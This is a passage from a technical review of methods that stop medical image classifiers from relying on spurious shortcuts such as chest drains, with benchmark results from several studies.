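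The most direct method is to cover the shortcut or crop it out. Cropping worked well for surgical ink. It works less well for features that reveal the hospital, because they remain in the rest of the image. Covering a chest drain is risky because it lies across the lung. Covering random patches during training needs no labels, but Boland and colleagues warn that this can hide small signs of disease and does not target the shortcut.

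Rebalancing the training data stops the shortcut from helping to predict the diagnosis. In the invented drain example, only 200 of the 10,000 radiographs showed a pneumothorax without a drain, while 8,820 showed neither. To show the network all four combinations equally often, a developer could repeat images from the rarer combinations, which would mean repeating each undrained pneumothorax about 44 times. Alternatively, the developer could cut every combination to 180 images, the number in the rarest one (a drain but no pneumothorax), and discard more than 9,000 images.

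Group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO) changes the training objective from the average loss, a measure of error, to the loss in the worst subgroup. It looks for the network weights θ that minimise

largest of L_1(θ), L_2(θ), …, L_G(θ)

where L_g is the average loss in subgroup g, such as undrained pneumothoraces. In practice, the software trains on every subgroup at each step but gives more weight to those with persistently high losses.

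This can fail when a large network memorises the few images in the smallest subgroup. Delzer and Bender describe the usual remedies, which are to penalise large network weights, stop training early and add C/√n_g to each subgroup's loss, where n_g is the number of images in that subgroup. With C = 1, this adds 0.35 to the loss for a subgroup of 8 images and 0.05 for one of 392.

Feature separation splits the network's description of an image into two lists of numbers, z_1 for the disease and z_2 for the shortcut. Training minimises

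average of the disease and shortcut losses + λ × D(z_1, z_2)

where D measures how strongly the two lists depend on each other and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Adversarial training, a related method, uses one list. A second classifier tries to predict the shortcut from it, and the network learns to make that classifier fail.

In February 2026, Müller and Berens compared these approaches on three tasks, each with its own dataset: classifying handwritten digits, where the shortcut was stroke thickness; detecting fluid around the lung in CheXpert, where it was the patient's sex; and detecting drusen (deposits under the retina) in OCT scans, where it was an artificial filter pattern. The shortcut matched the label in 95% of training images. The table shows AUROC on test images where the researchers reversed that link, and training time in minutes.

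| Method | CheXpert AUROC | CheXpert time | OCT AUROC | OCT time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.46 | 6 | 0.74 | 5 |
| Rebalancing | 0.84 | 2 | 0.90 | 6 |
| Adversarial training | 0.64 | 19 | 0.93 | 11 |
| Separation by distance correlation | 0.49 | 14 | 0.88 | 11 |
| Distance correlation and rebalancing | 0.85 | 3 | 0.98 | 10 |
| Separation by mutual information | 0.85 | 52 | 0.97 | 76 |

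Müller and Berens favour distance correlation with rebalancing, which was among the most accurate methods and much faster than mutual information. On chest radiographs, however, any difference from rebalancing alone was within the variation between training runs (0.04 to 0.05). Adding distance correlation did remove more of the shortcut, the patient's sex, from the disease features. A simple classifier could predict sex from them with 54% accuracy, compared with 67% after rebalancing alone and 85% after ordinary training. But a network can encode sex without using it to predict disease, so rebalancing alone is a sensible first choice when every image has a shortcut label.

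The benefit also depends on how often the shortcut matches the label. On the digits, no method helped substantially until the two matched in more than 85% of the relevant training images. On CheXpert, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%.

### With labels on a small set

A network that relies on chest drains may still have learned useful signs of a collapsed lung but give them too little weight. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, therefore freezes the features and retrains only the final layer on a small balanced set.

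*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation*, a September 2026 study, leaves even the model's final layer unchanged. Its simplest method adjusts the scores of images with and without a drain separately, as if pneumothorax were equally common in both groups. The invented model that detects both drains and the line at the edge of a collapsed lung gave an untreated patient with a visible line a 12% probability of pneumothorax. Adjusting both groups to the overall prevalence of 10% raises this to 40%, the same as a model that ignored drains would give.

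A second method works during training and minimises

ordinary loss + λ × ½ (S_1 + S_0)

where S_1 is the gap in average score between drained and undrained pneumothoraces, measured as a standard deviation, and S_0 is the same for images without pneumothorax.

The researchers chose training images so that 75% of those with a pneumothorax had a drain and 75% of the others did not. They tested the models on pairs of images that fitted this pattern and on pairs that contradicted it, in which only the patient without a pneumothorax had a drain. The table gives the AUROCs before and after the simple adjustment. SIIM-ACR is another public pneumothorax collection, and MedImageInsight is a large pretrained image encoder.

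| Model and data | Fitting pairs, before | Fitting pairs, after | Contradicting pairs, before | Contradicting pairs, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 0.995 | 0.73 | 0.226 | 0.73 |
| DenseNet-121, SIIM-ACR | 0.991 | 0.893 | 0.496 | 0.731 |
| MedImageInsight, CheXpert | 0.899 | 0.731 | 0.640 | 0.895 |

With DenseNet-121, the adjustment did better than the competing methods on both datasets. But each test set had only 100 images, 25 of each kind, so an AUROC of 0.73 could be off by about 0.14 either way. With MedImageInsight the gap reversed, which suggests overcorrection.

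Like other recalibration, the adjustment keeps the order of scores among images without a chest drain, so the model gets no better at telling an untreated pneumothorax from a healthy chest in those images. Applying it also requires knowing whether each new patient has a drain.

Distillation needs a small clean set of images but no shortcut labels on the rest. Boland and colleagues first train a "teacher" network on the clean set. They then train a "student" on the full biased dataset to minimise

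diagnosis loss + the sum over layers of the divergence between the teacher's and the student's probabilities

with a simple classifier at each layer supplying the probabilities. Matching the teacher at intermediate layers worked better than matching only its final answer. On chest radiographs, skin lesions and synthetic brain scans, the students outperformed ordinary training and several other correction methods. In many cases they did about as well as a network trained on data without the shortcut. The shortcuts were mostly artificial, though, and in a hospital someone would have to make sure that the teacher's images really were clean.

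### Without shortcut labels

Counterfactual distillation uses an image generator to edit each training image until the model changes its diagnosis. A doctor then judges whether the disease itself has changed. If only the shortcut has changed, the edited image goes into the training data with its original label. Delzer and Bender made four edits per image, which would mean 4,000 judgements for a dataset of 1,000 images. In their tests, a network trained on balanced data replaced the doctor.

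An AI agent can also look for the shortcut inside the model. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) tested this in November 2026 on 1,152 CheXpert radiographs. Half showed both a pneumothorax and a drain and half showed neither, so the labels did not determine which of the two a classifier should detect.

The researchers used a frozen RAD-DINO encoder and broke its output down into 12,288 simpler features. They kept the 120 that best separated the two kinds of image and asked Claude Opus 5.5, a language model, to score them. One version of the agent looked for tubes and lines. The other looked for anything that was not evidence of pneumothorax, and also picked out ECG leads, printed text and image borders. The researchers then worked out the directions in which the encoder's output varied with these cues, and penalised the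 classifier for relying on them:

penalty = λ × (rate of change of the score along the direction)²

They measured accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of pneumothorax and drain. It was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% when they trained the same classifier on balanced data. Several agent-guided versions matched or exceeded 56.0%. Accuracy on undrained pneumothoraces must have been at least as high as these figures, but the researchers do not report it separately.

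This is a promising way to find a shortcut, but 56% is little better than guessing on a yes-or-no question. The test set had 25 patients per combination, so a single patient changes the accuracy by four points. The method also depended on drain labels, because the researchers estimated the directions from 600 images they had balanced by drain status and chose the settings on 100 labelled patients.

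### When shortcut labels are scarce

In a 2026 reproducibility study, Delzer and Bender tested five correction methods under harsh conditions. Most of the datasets had 1,000 images, and the smallest subgroups had eight images for training and two for validation. They ran four of the methods twice, once with true shortcut labels and once with labels inferred from clusters of saliency maps. The fifth, counterfactual distillation, needs no shortcut labels.

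Two of the methods first find the direction in the network's features that corresponds to the shortcut. Projection then removes the component along that direction from the features. The sensitivity penalty instead discourages the model from responding to it, much like Fel and colleagues' penalty.

The table shows accuracy in the worst subgroup for two medical tasks. The first is finding breast cancer metastases in tissue slides from two hospitals, whose slides differ in colour. The second is judging the maturity of ovarian follicles, with size as the shortcut.

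| Method | Tissue, true labels | Tissue, inferred labels | Follicles, true labels | Follicles, inferred labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 42.1% | 42.1% | 48.1% | 48.1% |
| Last-layer retraining | 60.5% | 57.5% | 70.8% | 66.7% |
| Group DRO | 75.6% | 38.6% | 66.7% | 59.3% |
| Projection | 65.3% | 32.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Sensitivity penalty | 54.9% | 34.7% | 66.7% | 45.8% |
| Counterfactual distillation | 36.2% | 36.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

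Last-layer retraining was the only method that improved results on both tasks, whether it used true or inferred labels. Group DRO was the best method on the tissue slides with true labels, but with inferred labels it did worse than no correction. Counterfactual distillation did best overall across nine dataset versions, with the highest accuracy averaged over subgroups on six of the nine. However, most of those datasets contained faces or simple squares, and the network used as a judge was trained on balanced data that a hospital with scarce labels would not have.

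Even with manual clustering, the researchers obtained inferred labels good enough to use for only five of the nine versions. In one small subgroup of face images, only 20% of the labels were correct. When a subgroup has two validation images, classifying one more correctly raises its accuracy by 50 percentage points, so choosing the best settings is partly luck.

### Other shortcuts, lost accuracy and new hospitals

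A model trained not to use one shortcut may still use another. Fay, Reguigui and colleagues (2025), in *MIMM-X*, trained networks to detect fluid around the lung on CheXpert images in which both sex and age were strongly linked to the diagnosis. On images with the links reversed, networks trained in the ordinary way were 42.6% accurate. Separating out only one of the two shortcuts raised accuracy to 51.0% on average, and separating out both raised it to 70.4%. Rebalancing for both did about as well, at 70.3%. Developers can therefore correct for more than one shortcut at once, but these methods require them to name each one in advance.

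The same shortcut can also return in another form. When Fel and colleagues penalised a network for using the background in bird photographs, the network began to encode the background in a different direction, which the penalty did not cover. Updating the penalised direction every 50 training steps largely solved this. A frozen encoder, like the one in their radiograph experiment, cannot change its features in this way.

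A second objection is that correction may lower average accuracy. In another experiment, Fay and colleagues estimated age group from brain scans. Their method lowered accuracy from 96.3% to 84.2% on images that followed the training pattern, but raised it from 27.2% to 82.8% on images with the pattern reversed. Much of the lost accuracy had therefore come from the shortcuts. Correction does not always reduce average performance. In Müller and Berens's benchmark, rebalancing raised the AUROC on the ordinary CheXpert test images from 0.79 to 0.88.

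The loss matters more when the supposed shortcut carries real medical information, as age often does. Boland and colleagues note that feature separation often assumes the shortcut is entirely irrelevant to the disease. Drains are an easier case, because patients who have one are already being treated and are less important to detect.

There is less evidence on whether a correction tuned at one hospital works at another. Reversing the link within a dataset tests whether a model relies on a known shortcut, but the scanners and patients stay the same. The separate adjustment for images with and without drains looks especially vulnerable, because a new scanner could shift the scores of both groups.

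Even within one dataset, a method's success can depend on how the shortcut is distributed. In another version of the tissue data, each type of tissue came mostly from a different hospital, and counterfactual distillation raised accuracy in the worst subgroup from 9.2% to 45.9%. In the version shown in the table, where only the cancer images came mostly from one hospital, it lowered that accuracy. However, Boland and colleagues' student models often kept their advantage on images from outside the training distribution. Last-layer retraining is also quick enough to repeat at each hospital that has labelled cases from every subgroup.

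### Confident errors after the repair

Most of these studies report only accuracy or AUROC after the correction. The main exception is a 2020 study by Jones and colleagues, which also tested deferral on models trained with Group DRO. After ordinary training, deferral sometimes lowered accuracy in the worst subgroup, but after Group DRO it improved accuracy in every subgroup. This is direct evidence that better training can make confident predictions more reliable, although Group DRO required subgroup labels on the training images.

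*Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* treats shortcuts as a calibration problem, but it evaluates its corrections by AUROC and does not count confident errors. In the invented model, these errors increase even though the model no longer relies on drains. Before the adjustment, a system that deferred every case with confidence below 90% missed 80 untreated pneumothoraces without a visible line. After the adjustment, it still misses all 80, with 95% confidence instead of 99%, and also misses 320 treated pneumothoraces without a visible line that it previously deferred. The number of confident misses therefore rises from 80 to 400, although doctors already know about the 320 treated patients.
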